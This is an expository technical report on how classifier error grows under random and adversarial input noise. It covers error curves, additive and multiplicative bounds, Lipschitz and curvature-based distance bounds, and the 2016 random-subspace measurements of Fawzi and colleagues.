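# Graceful degradation of classifiers under input corruption: bounds on the error and their tests on data

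## Classifiers, perturbations and error curves

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers fit it to examples whose labels they know, then count its mistakes on other examples, usually clean ones. In use, camera noise, poor focus and sensor drift corrupt the inputs, and the classifier makes more mistakes. A classifier degrades gracefully if its error rises slowly and predictably as the corruption gets stronger. Mathematicians have proved several bounds on that rise, and many of them include the number of measurements in an input as a factor. A classifier simple enough to work out by hand is enough to explain the terms in these bounds.

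### Inputs, labels and errors

An input is a list of numbers, its features, and the input dimension d is the length of that list. A 28 by 28 grey image has one brightness value per pixel, so d = 784. A 32 by 32 colour image has three values per pixel, so d = 3072. Each input is a point in a space with d axes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines a classifier as a function that computes one score per label at each point and returns the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie and the output changes from one label to another.

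Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the error set, which contains every point in the input space that the classifier mislabels. Training fixes this set, and corruption then moves the inputs, some of them into it. The clean error is the share of uncorrupted test inputs that lie in the error set, and the corrupted error is the share that lie in it after a specified corruption. An error curve plots corrupted error against the size of the perturbation, starting at the clean error. As Ford and colleagues point out, these definitions assume that corruption doesn't change an input's correct label. That assumption is safe for faint noise on a photograph of a frog, but doubtful when the noise hides the frog.

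The distance to the boundary is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label of a given input. For most classifiers nobody can compute it exactly. The exception that matters here is the linear classifier with two labels, which Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, write as w·x + b: multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products, add a constant b, and return one label if the total is positive and the other if it is not. Its boundary is flat (a straight line when d = 2), and an input x lies at distance

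m = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

from it, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Take weights (3, 4), constant −5 and the input (2, 1). The total is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, the weight vector has length 5, and so m = 1. The shortest label-changing perturbation runs straight at the boundary, from (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). A correctly labelled input at m = 1 from a flat boundary, in whatever dimension, will serve as the example from here on.

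### How long a perturbation is

Gaussian noise of scale σ adds to each feature an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The squared Euclidean length of the noise is the sum of the squared changes. Each squared change averages σ², so with d features the sum averages dσ², which suggests a length near σ√d. For σ = 0.1 this gives 0.17 at d = 3, 2.8 at d = 784 and 5.5 at d = 3072.

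In high dimension, the squared length of the noise is usually close to its mean. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that for t below 1, the probability of a relative deviation of t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/8) in d dimensions. For t = 0.25 and d = 784, this is under half a percent, so noise with σ = 0.1 almost always has a length between 2.4 and 3.1. For the same t and d = 3, the bound is 1.95, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1, and the length of noise in three dimensions does in fact vary a good deal.

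The noise concentrates at a distance from the origin, even though its density is highest at the origin, because a high-dimensional region has very little volume near its centre. The *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) give this explanation and prove that, for σ = 1 and d of at least 100, the length of the noise is within 10 of √d with probability at least 0.99. The width of this band does not grow with d, so it shrinks relative to the length as d increases.

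We can measure the size of a perturbation by its Euclidean length or by the largest change in any single feature. If each of d features changes by ε, the largest change is ε for any d, but the Euclidean length is √(dε²) = ε√d. A change of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels has length 2.8, the same as typical Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

The distance to the same boundary can differ greatly between the two measures. If all d weights in the example are equal, a perturbation that pushes every feature the wrong way by ε moves the input ε√d towards the boundary. Since the boundary is at distance m = 1, the input reaches it at ε = 1/√d, or 0.036 when d = 784. If only the first weight differs from zero, a case that Franceschi and colleagues also consider, changes to the other 783 features have no effect on the classification, and the first feature must change by 1. The Euclidean distance is 1 in both cases.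 A bound on the error therefore has little meaning unless its author states how the size of a perturbation is measured.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, scale the noise on each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation, so that features in different units, such as blood pressure and cell radius, receive comparable noise. They leave categorical features such as sex unchanged. The d in the typical noise length σ√d should therefore count only the features that receive noise. Their heart-disease data have 28 inputs, 19 of them categorical, so at most nine receive noise. In units of the features' standard deviations, the typical length is about 3σ, compared with 5.3σ if all 28 inputs were counted. They also run versions in which each numeric feature receives noise only with some probability p, which shortens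 the typical length to about σ√(pd) when all d features are numeric.

Some corruptions, such as fog and motion blur, have no natural length. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes these among 15 corruption types, each with five fixed levels of severity. Error can still be plotted against severity level, but the level can't be substituted for σ in a formula.

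### Random and worst-case perturbations

A random perturbation is drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the classifier. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the most damaging one within a stated size limit and has to be found by search. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes the two by whether one asks if any perturbation within a given radius changes the label or what proportion of them do. Zhao considers the proportion more practical when there is no attacker, since a safety case usually needs the risk to stay under a threshold rather than to be zero.

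In the linear example, no perturbation of Euclidean length below 1 changes the label, but at every length above 1 some perturbation does, so the worst-case result changes in a single step. Gaussian noise behaves differently because nearly all of its length is parallel to the boundary. At d = 784, noise with a typical length of 1 has σ = 1/28, so it would need a deviation of 28 standard deviations in one particular direction to cross the boundary. The general ratio between worst-case and Gaussian robustness is covered with the bounds from the distance to the boundary.

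### Corrupted inputs and corrupted training data

The word "corruption" is also used for flaws in training data. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels in the training set, corrupted features in the training set, and corrupted test inputs to a model trained on clean data. Graceful degradation, as defined above, concerns only the last of these.

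An error curve in this report follows a fixed classifier as its inputs are corrupted, as when Levene and Harris inject noise during testing. Corrupting the training data can produce a similar-looking curve, but each point on it belongs to a newly trained classifier with its own error set, so bounds on one kind of curve do not carry over to the other. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026) corrupts training data in this way, damaging 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the values by label noise, missing values or outliers, and tracks the effect on performance. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) degrades sequence reads in a training set and finds that agreement among three of its classifiers breaks down only when the probability of picking a read and the probability of degrading it both reach 0.75.

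### The error curve of a linear classifier

Only the noise component perpendicular to the decision boundary can change a linear classifier's prediction. This component is a weighted sum of the d noise values, with weights w/‖w‖. Because the noise values are independent and normal with variance σ², their weighted sum is also normal, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The squared weights add up to 1, so the component has standard deviation σ for any d.

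The classifier errs when this component carries the input more than m towards the boundary. The probability of that is

error = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(t) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Ford and colleagues state the same relation in reverse, with the error known and the distance to be found. For m = 1:

| σ | m/σ | Error Φ(−m/σ) | Typical noise length, d = 3 | d = 784 | d = 3072 |
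|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.43 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.87 | 14 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 1.7 | 28 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 3.5 | 56 | 111 |

The dimension affects the last three columns but not the error. The error curve is almost flat at first, is steepest near σ = 0.71, where the error is about 8%, and then levels off towards 50%, the error of random guessing. Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the error by about 700, while doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplies the error by less than 2.

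This curve is exact, but usually only a looser bound is available. *Mathematics of Data Science* derives the standard tail bound for a normal variable, which caps the error at exp(−m²/2σ²). For m = 1, the bound is 13.5% at σ = 0.5, where the true error is 2.3%, and 88% at σ = 2, where the true error is 30.9%. The bound is correct at every σ, but at σ = 2 it is too loose to be useful in practice.

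With three or more labels there are several boundaries, and the error depends on the angles between them, as *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) explains. For two boundaries, each at distance 1, and σ = 0.5, the error is between 2.3% and 4.6%. The same paper extends its Gaussian calculation to other noise that is independent from feature to feature, if d is large and the noise satisfies Lyapunov's condition, a technical condition under which sums become approximately normal. The weights must also be spread across many features. If the noise moves every feature by exactly 0.5, up or down at random, a classifier with many equal weights and m = 1 has an error close to 2.3%, but one that relies on a single feature makes no errors, because a shift of 0.5 is too small to cross a boundary at distance 1.

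A real test set contains inputs at many distances from the boundary, and its error curve is the average of their separate curves. If an input starts on the wrong side, its curve falls from 100% towards 50%, because noise sometimes pushes it back across the boundary into the right label. Suppose that 95% of inputs lie at distance 1 on the right side and 5% at distance 1 on the wrong side. At σ = 1 the corrupted error is 19.3%, which is 14.3 percentage points above the clean error of 5%. The flip rate, the share of predictions that change for better or worse, is 15.9%. Zhao's definition of robustness concerns flips, because it compares the noisy prediction with the clean one, while Ford and colleagues define their error set by the true label. The gap between the corrupted error and the flip rate widens as the clean error grows.

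### Two places for a dimension factor

A dimension factor is the part of a bound that depends on d. "Error times a dimension factor" can describe two forms of bound that behave very differently.

In one form, the factor multiplies the size of the perturbation. The linear classifier already has such a factor, but measuring size by σ hides it. If L is the typical length of the noise, then σ = L/√d, and the error becomes Φ(−m√d/L). For m = 1 and L = 2, the error is 15.9% at d = 4, 2.3% at d = 16 and 0.003% at d = 64. Such a factor stretches the error curve horizontally. A higher dimension looks harmful if the author holds ε fixed, helpful if L is fixed and irrelevant if σ is fixed.

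In the other form, the factor multiplies the error rate itself, so the corrupted error is at most K(d) times the clean error. This stretches the curve upwards, but an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound is uninformative above that level. With a clean error of 1% and a factor of 1.01 to the power d, the bound is 1.03% for three features and passes 100% at 463 features, fewer than the 784 in a small grey image.

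## What counts as graceful degradation

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from the design of computers that keep running when parts fail. *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues, 1973) treats fault tolerance as a matter of degree, ranging from total collapse through reduced capacity to no visible effect. It also separates loss of correctness (wrong results) from loss of availability (late results or none). A plain classifier returns a label for any input, however noisy, so it can only lose correctness, and nothing in the label shows when it is wrong.

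By 1975, "gracefully degrading" described a class of machine. Borgerson and Freitas (1975), in *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*, modelled how such machines crash, with resource exhaustion as one of four causes. *A measure of graceful degradation in parallel-computer systems* scores a damaged machine by the number of data-flow paths it still has, each consisting of a processor, switches and a memory. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, have the designer specify a preferred behaviour and weaker, tolerated behaviours for worse conditions. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful degradation via versions*, wanted such specifications because fault-tolerant designs assume a limit on simultaneous failures, and real systems sometimes exceed it. A bound on a classifier's error has the same structure, since it fixes in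 advance how much worse the results may get at each size of perturbation.

Neural-network researchers applied the phrase to damaged inputs as well as damaged machines. *The Appeal of PDP*, a 1986 chapter by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton on networks of simple connected units, describes a small network that recalls the smell of a rose from the sight of one. It has four input units and four output units, and every connection has strength 0.25, positive or negative. With a perfect input, the four contributions to each output have the same sign and add up to a strength of 1. If one input value is missing, the strength drops to 0.75 but the sign is still right. The same arithmetic gives 0.5 for one reversed input value, 0 for two, and 0.5 with the wrong sign for three.

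Each reversal reduces the output strength by the same amount, but a label read from the output's sign is right after one reversal, undecided after two and wrong after three. Gradual degradation is therefore possible only for an error rate taken over many inputs or many draws of the noise, not for a single label on a single input.

### Differences, ratios and ceilings

Write e(0) for the clean error and e(s) for the corrupted error at perturbation size s. An additive bound limits the difference between them, and a multiplicative bound limits the ratio:

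additive: e(s) − e(0) ≤ g(s)

multiplicative: e(s) ≤ K(s) · e(0)

Here g and K are functions fixed in advance, with g(0) = 0 and K(0) = 1. If corruption raises the error from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but the classifier makes ten times as many mistakes. A rise from 20% to 30% is a much larger difference, 10 percentage points, but the number of mistakes grows only by a factor of 1.5.

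Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on the consequences of the mistakes. If every mistake does the same harm, the added harm is proportional to the difference, which is 9,000 mistakes per million inputs in the first example and 100,000 in the second. If a fixed team has to correct the mistakes by hand, the ratio matters more, because in the first example a team sized for 1,000 mistakes now receives 10,000.

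The multiplicative bound is too strict when the clean error is zero. Any finite K times zero is zero, so the classifier must also make no mistakes under corruption. The linear classifier with every input at distance 1 on the right side of the boundary has zero clean error, and it fails the multiplicative test for every K even though its error at σ = 0.25 is only 0.003%.

The ratio of corrupted to clean error is also hard to measure when the clean error is small. Levene and Harris test a breast-cancer classifier on a quarter of 569 cases and report 97.2% accuracy, or about four mistakes in 142 cases. If noise raised the count to 12, the ratio would be 3. With three clean mistakes instead of four, the ratio would be 4, but the increase in error rate would only change from 5.6 to 6.3 percentage points.

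A multiplicative bound implies an additive one, since it limits the rise in error to (K − 1) · e(0). An additive bound limits the error to 1 + g/e(0) times the clean error, and this factor grows without limit as the clean error shrinks. A fixed K is therefore very strict for accurate classifiers and very loose for poor ones. If the clean error is 50%, for example, K = 2 allows any error up to 100%.

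Levene and Harris instead use an absolute ceiling, the smallest θ such that the corrupted loss stays at or below θ with a chosen probability over the noise (95% in their experiments). For classifiers, the loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, halved so that a maximally wrong prediction scores 1. An average score of at most θ means an error of at most 4θ, because every misclassified input scores at least 0.25. The score is at least that high because the correct label has no more probability than the label the classifier picked. On clean digits, their classifier scores 0.0137, which limits the error to at most 5.5%; the actual error is 2.1%.

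### A bound at every input

These bounds all concern averages over inputs, and an average can hide a badly affected minority. Suppose that 99% of inputs lie at distance 4 from a flat boundary and 1% at distance 0.1, all on the correct side. At σ = 1 the average error is 0.46%, but the error for the inputs near the boundary is 46%. The minority may also be a recognisable group, since *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* found that standard models are significantly more robust on some classes than on others.

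A stricter definition would cap the probability of a wrong label at h(s) for each input separately. But even a perfect classifier cannot be equally robust everywhere, as Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*. They define an input's radius of robustness as the largest r such that every perturbation shorter than r leaves the label correct. Some inputs lie very close to the true border between two classes, so no classifier can give them all a large radius.

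If a rule labels blood pressure "high" above 140, patients with readings of 139 and 141 have different correct labels, so their safe intervals can't overlap. The two radii add up to at most 2, and a classifier that gives the second patient a radius of 1.9 can give the first at most 0.1. If the classifier puts its boundary at 140 and the gauge adds noise with σ = 5, it mislabels the second patient 42% of the time. For readings still closer to 140, the error rate approaches 50% for any σ above zero. A cap h(s) that is the same for every input can therefore be small only if a gap separates the classes. When they touch, as here, the cap has to be about 50% even for faint noise, which makes it useless.

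Letting the cap depend on the input's distance to the boundary solves this problem. For a linear classifier under Gaussian noise, Φ(−m/σ) already has this form. Giraudon and colleagues derive a similar bound for logistic regression with two labels, when the noise on each feature is uniform between −ε and ε. An input at Euclidean distance r from the boundary receives a wrong label with probability at most exp(−r²/(2ε²)). For r = 1, the bound is 0.03% at ε = 0.25 and 13.5% at ε = 0.5.

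Differences in distance also affect comparisons between classifiers. The average radius over a test set is lower if the set contains more borderline inputs, and removing a single input can change the smallest radius. Giraudon and colleagues correct for this by dividing each radius by a measure of how easy the input is, computed from the classifier's loss. For two-label logistic regression, that measure is the absolute value of the total w·x + b. With the earlier weights (3, 4) and constant −5, the input (2, 1) has total 5 and radius 1, while (3, 1) has total 8 and radius 1.6. Both ratios are 0.2, as they are for every correctly labelled input, so the choice of inputs no longer matters. For deep networks, they claim only that the relation is approximately linear.

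### Hard cases

A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so noise never changes its predictions. With two equally common labels, its error is 50% at every noise level, so the additive rise is zero and the factor is 1. It passes every test that measures only change. Levene and Harris note more generally that robustness is uninformative when the baseline performance is inadequate. Any claim of graceful degradation should therefore come with the clean error.

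The constant classifier's error is also a better yardstick for large rises in error than 100% is. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) tests classifiers on noisy versions of small colour photographs, with a classifier matched to each noise level. On a yes/no question about red pixels, accuracy falls from 96.7% at the lightest noise to 73.2% at the heaviest. Always answering "no" would score about 73%, so a 23.5-point rise in error is enough to make the classifier no better than a fixed answer. The classifier changes with the noise level, so these figures are not an error curve for one fixed classifier, but the same comparison applies to such a curve.

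Well-separated classes raise a different difficulty, because their error curve, like that of the linear example with m = 1, is flat at first and then climbs steeply. Someone who drew a straight line from zero through that example's error at σ = 0.25 would expect 0.013% at σ = 1, where the actual error is more than a thousand times higher. The curve is predictable to anyone who knows the formula and the distance, but not to someone who has seen only the flat part. An additive bound of 5 points holds for this classifier at σ = 0.5 and fails at σ = 1, so a claim of graceful degradation also needs a stated range of noise. (How steep an error curve can possibly be is a matter for the bounds that multiply the error rate, and the shapes that researchers fit to real curves belong with the measurements.)

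Error can also fall under mild noise. Levene and Harris expect the loss to fluctuate around its clean value when σ is small, and a larger dip is possible if many of the clean mistakes lie just across the boundary. Suppose that 95% of inputs lie at distance 1 on the right side and 5% at distance 0.1 on the wrong side:

| σ | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
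| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 15.1% | 2.3% | 17.4% | 17.8% |

At σ = 0.25, noise corrects about a third of the mistakes and introduces almost no new ones. The additive and multiplicative bounds both allow this because they limit only increases in error. A definition based on the absolute size of the change would wrongly penalise the classifier for improving. At σ = 0.5, the error is almost the same as without noise, although more than 4% of the predictions have changed.

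### Error and stability

If corruption makes b of n predictions go from correct to wrong and c from wrong to correct, the error changes by (b − c)/n, and the flip rate, the share of predictions whose correctness changes, is (b + c)/n. A low flip rate therefore guarantees a small change in error, but the error can also change little when the flip rate is high, if b and c are both large and nearly equal.

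Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, measured both the flip rate and the net loss of accuracy for models that find a button or text field in a screenshot from a written instruction. They compared 390 original screenshots with altered versions of the same pages. They tested three models with two kinds of instruction and two reasoning settings, which gave 12 configurations and 4,680 matched pairs for each alteration. Randomising button order and visual style flipped 698 outcomes (14.9%), 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. Shrinking the page to 70% zoom flipped 726 (15.5%), 485 from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right. The flip rates are nearly equal, but the net loss of accuracy is 1.2 percentage points for the style change and 5.2 for the zoom.

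Wang and colleagues describe the net effect of the style change as statistically indistinguishable from zero. They tested each configuration separately, and one of the 12 style tests reached significance at the 5% level, compared with nine of the 12 zoom tests. Applying their test to all 4,680 style pairs at once would give a p-value of about 0.03, but that is too low because the same 390 tasks recur in every configuration, so the pairs are not independent. A small real loss is therefore possible but not established. Apparent gains call for the same caution. One model's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.1% under the style change in one configuration, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

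These models return a position on the screen rather than a label from a list, and Wang and colleagues score it as a hit or a miss. They do not count a move from one wrong button to another as a flip, so the share of predictions that changed may be higher than 14.9%. In classification with three or more labels, a change from one wrong label to another also leaves the error unchanged, but it does add to the flip rate.

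Stability can be measured without correct labels. Levene and Harris use the mean squared difference between a network's outputs on clean and noisy inputs, and *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* uses the probability that noise leaves the predicted class unchanged. But both measures can rate an input as highly stable even when the classifier gets it wrong with and without noise. Graceful degradation concerns the error, so the flip rate (how often noise changes the predicted class) is a second measurement to report alongside it.

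### Worst-case, certified and calibrated

Worst-case robustness depends only on whether any perturbation within a given distance of an input causes a mistake, not on how many do. Suppose 1% of the perturbations within that distance cause a mistake on one input and 99% do on another. Neither input is robust in this sense, although random noise would rarely cause a mistake on the first and would nearly always cause one on the second.

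Certified robustness adds a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation of a given input smaller than some radius changes its label. A probabilistic certificate allows a small chance of failure. The classifier may be safe well beyond the certified radius, so a small radius is no evidence of steep degradation. One common method, randomised smoothing, replaces the classifier with a new one that returns whichever label the original gives most often on noisy copies of the input. The certificate applies to the new classifier and not to the original, whose error curve is unchanged. The method also takes a lot of computation, and one implementation cited in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* draws 100,000 noisy copies per input.

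A classifier is calibrated if the confidence it assigns to its predictions matches how often they are correct, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. It can stay calibrated even if faint noise raises its error from 1% to 30%, provided its confidence falls to match. A classifier whose error rises only from 1% to 3% degrades slowly, but it is badly calibrated if its confidence stays at 99.9% throughout. The Brier score mixes error with calibration, so it can worsen even when the predicted label stays correct. With two labels, if noise lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.01 to 0.16, although the classifier still returns the right label.

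## Bounds from the distance to the decision boundary

An input far from the decision boundary can tolerate more noise before its predicted class changes than one close to it. To bound the error using this fact, we need a lower bound on the distance and a rule for how much noise an input at that distance can tolerate. The simplest way to get both is to limit how fast the classifier's score can change as the input changes.

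### The Lipschitz argument

Suppose a classifier returns one label when its score is positive and the other when it is negative, and that moving the input a distance r, from any point and in any direction, changes the score by at most Lr. The smallest such L is the score's Lipschitz constant, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes as a measure of worst-case sensitivity to small input changes. If the score at some input is g, a perturbation must have length at least |g|/L to change the label, as *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out. With more than two labels, g is the highest score minus the second highest, and L limits the change in that difference.

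For a linear classifier, L is the length of the weight vector, so |g|/L equals the distance m to the boundary. For other classifiers, |g|/L is usually smaller than m, because L depends on the steepest part of the score. For example, the score tanh(x), with a single feature x, has its boundary at x = 0 and a slope of at most 1. At x = 3 the score is 0.995, so the guaranteed radius is also 0.995, although the distance to the boundary is 3.

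Only the ratio |g|/L matters, because multiplying every score by 100 also multiplies L by 100 but changes no label. Computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible for large networks, so engineers use upper estimates. One such estimate is the product of the layers' constants. For ten layers that can each double a distance, the estimate is 1,024, even if the distance between two inputs never doubles in all ten. Self-attention, the central operation of transformers, in general has no finite L, as von Berg and colleagues note, so the guaranteed radius is zero.

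Now add Gaussian noise of scale σ, whose typical length is σ√d. The guarantee covers noise of that length only if

σ < |g| / (L√d).

For a guaranteed radius of 1 and d = 784, the limit is σ = 0.036. At σ = 0.03, the noise has length above 1 with probability less than one in ten million, by the tail bound quoted earlier for the length of Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.04, nearly every draw is longer than 1, so the guarantee gives no useful bound on the error. But if the classifier is linear, the error at σ = 0.04 is Φ(−25), which is effectively zero, and even at σ = 0.25 it is only 0.003%. The Lipschitz argument is exact for this classifier under worst-case perturbations, so the bound is loose here only because it treats random noise as if it were aimed at the boundary.

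### Random directions and random subspaces

In a high dimension d, a random direction is nearly parallel to any flat boundary fixed in advance. If an arrow of length 1 points in a random direction, the squares of its d components add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The component towards the boundary therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and a step of length r in that direction brings the input only about r/√d closer. To reach a boundary at distance m, the step has to be about m√d long.

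Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to random noise as the smallest length at which a perturbation along a randomly drawn direction, forwards or backwards, changes the label. With a flat boundary at distance 1 and d = 784, this length is above 42 for half the draws, below about 14 for one in twenty, and above about 450 for another one in twenty. The factor √d = 28 gives the scale of these lengths but is not a safe limit, because Gaussian noise with a typical length of m√d has σ = m, and the linear classifier's error is already 15.9% at that σ.

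They also consider a mixture of chance and malice. Chance picks a subspace with k dimensions, and an attacker then picks the shortest label-changing perturbation inside it. With k = 1 this is the random case, and with k = d the attacker has a free hand. (Their paper writes m for the subspace dimension, but here m remains the distance to the boundary.) Let ρ be the length of the attacker's perturbation. For a linear classifier, their first theorem gives

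√ζ₁ · √(d/k) ≤ ρ/m ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/k),

where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/k) + 2 ln(1/δ)/k)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/k)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/k)))).

With q labels, the inequalities hold with probability above 1 − 2(q + 1)δ over the choice of subspace. For a single boundary, the proof gives 1 − 2δ.

Neither ζ₁ nor ζ₂ depends on d, and both approach 1 as k grows. For δ = 0.05, the ratio ρ/m lies between 0.90 and 1.13 times √(d/k) when k = 250, and between 0.31 and 33 times √d when k = 1. With k = 1, d = 784 and m = 1, ρ therefore lies between 8.7 and 920 with a probability of at least 90% for a single boundary. This lower bound on the probability falls as labels are added. At δ = 0.05 it reaches zero with nine labels, so a ten-label problem needs a smaller δ and hence a wider interval.

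Because of the square root in √(d/k), an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can change the label with a perturbation only about ten times as long as the worst-case one. For a photograph with 150,000 features, the factor is about 390 for a single random direction and about 120 for a random subspace of ten dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier with a very small worst-case distance is also vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and only slightly adversarial.

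### The proof for a flat boundary

Let u be the unit vector that points straight at the boundary. If the attacker is restricted to a subspace, it does best to move along the projection of u onto that subspace. If the projection has length c, each unit of movement brings the input closer to the boundary by c, so ρ = m/c. The theorem is therefore about the length of a fixed vector's projection onto a random subspace.

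Rotation preserves length, so the projection of a fixed unit vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace has the same length distribution as the first k components of a random unit vector. The squares of these components average 1/d each, so c² averages k/d and ρ is near m√(d/k). A standard tail bound limits how far c² is likely to be from its average, which gives ζ₁ and ζ₂. With more than two labels, the classifier has a separate boundary for each rival label, and the proof adds up the probabilities that the estimate fails at each one.

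### What curvature changes

A step of length m√d nearly parallel to the boundary is long enough that the boundary can curve significantly along the way. Over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius R bends away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R). For Gaussian noise, s² is about dσ², so the curvature in effect moves the boundary by about dσ²/(2R), towards the input or away from it.

With m = 1, σ = 0.5 and R = 100, the error depends on which way the boundary bends:

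| Shape of the boundary | Error, d = 3 | Error, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere with the input inside | 2.3% | 49% |
| Flat | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Sphere with the input outside | 2.3% | 0.004% |

In three dimensions the effective shift is under 0.004 and makes no visible difference. In 784 dimensions it is 0.98, almost the whole distance to the boundary. The dimension does not affect the error of a linear classifier at fixed σ, but it has a large effect when the boundary is curved. The distance to the boundary is 1 in all six cases, so any bound based on that distance alone has the same value for all of them.

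Fawzi and colleagues handle this with a measure of curvature for the entire boundary. At each boundary point, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays within the region of one label, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. It is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. Their second theorem concerns a smooth boundary between two labels and requires

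κm ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (k/d).

Then, with probability above 1 − 4δ,

(1 − 0.625 κmζ₂d/k) · √ζ₁ · √(d/k) ≤ ρ/m ≤ (1 + 2.25 κmζ₂d/k) · √ζ₂ · √(d/k).

At κ = 0, this reduces to the result for a flat boundary. At the largest curvature the condition allows, the two brackets equal 0.875 and 1.45, so curvature widens the interval but does not change the factor √(d/k).

The proof uses two balls, one on each side of the boundary, that touch it at the point nearest the input. A perturbation that reaches the ball on the far side must have crossed the boundary, which gives the upper limit. One that is still inside the ball on the near side cannot have crossed it, which gives the lower limit. The rest of the proof uses plane geometry to compare the distance along a slanted ray to a circle with the distance along the same ray to the circle's tangent.

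For several labels, Fawzi and colleagues impose the condition on each pairwise boundary separately and ignore labels whose boundaries are far away. They cannot impose it on the overall boundary, because that boundary has a sharp corner wherever three regions meet, and κ is infinite at a corner. With q labels, the simplified bounds (with constants 0.875 and 1.45) hold with probability above 1 − 4(q + 2)δ.

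The condition is strict for purely random noise. With k = 1, δ = 0.05 and d = 784, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 4.3 million times the distance m. Most of that factor comes from ζ₂, which is large because rare directions run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only at hundreds of times m. The calculation with spheres suggests that a much smaller radius is enough to keep the error rate close to its value for a flat boundary. At R = 4,000, for example, the error with the input inside the sphere is about 2.6%. For an attacker with a quarter of the dimensions, a radius of about 27 times m satisfies the condition.

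### The 2016 measurements

Fawzi and colleagues tested the factor √(d/k) on four combinations of network and data that were standard at the time. LeNet, a small convolutional network, classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, classified photographs from ImageNet. For each of 1,000 inputs they drew a random subspace, searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation inside it and in the whole space, and took the ratio of the two lengths. They reported the average ratio divided by √(d/k). Multiplying back gives these ratios:

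| Share of dimensions, k/d | Predicted | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.04 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.18 | 6.24 | 6.18 | 6.12 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.08 | 8.48 | 8.24 | 8.24 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The largest discrepancy is 10%. Individual inputs scatter more, especially on MNIST, where the standard deviation at k/d = 1/100 is about a third of the predicted ratio. A hundredth of MNIST's 784 dimensions is only about eight, and random eight-dimensional subspaces vary considerably, so even a perfectly flat boundary would give almost the same scatter, with an average ratio of about 11. On ImageNet, a hundredth of the dimensions is about 1,500 and chance variation is only around 2%, so the extra 4% must come from something else. Possible causes include the boundary's curvature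 and the search, which does not always find the shortest perturbation that changes the classification.

The table goes down to 1% of the dimensions and does not include the case of one random direction (k = 1). For that case the paper has one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "artichoke" after random noise, the worst perturbation in ten random dimensions, or the worst-case perturbation. The random noise is plainly visible, and the ten-dimensional perturbation is much less so. An average ratio would have been a poor summary for k = 1, because for a flat boundary, directions nearly parallel to the boundary make the average infinite.

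They also replaced the random subspace with one spanned by shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about one dimension for every 228 in the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, changed the label to "pineapple". The theorem does not cover this subspace, because it is not random, but the formula would still suggest a short perturbation, since √228 is only about 15.

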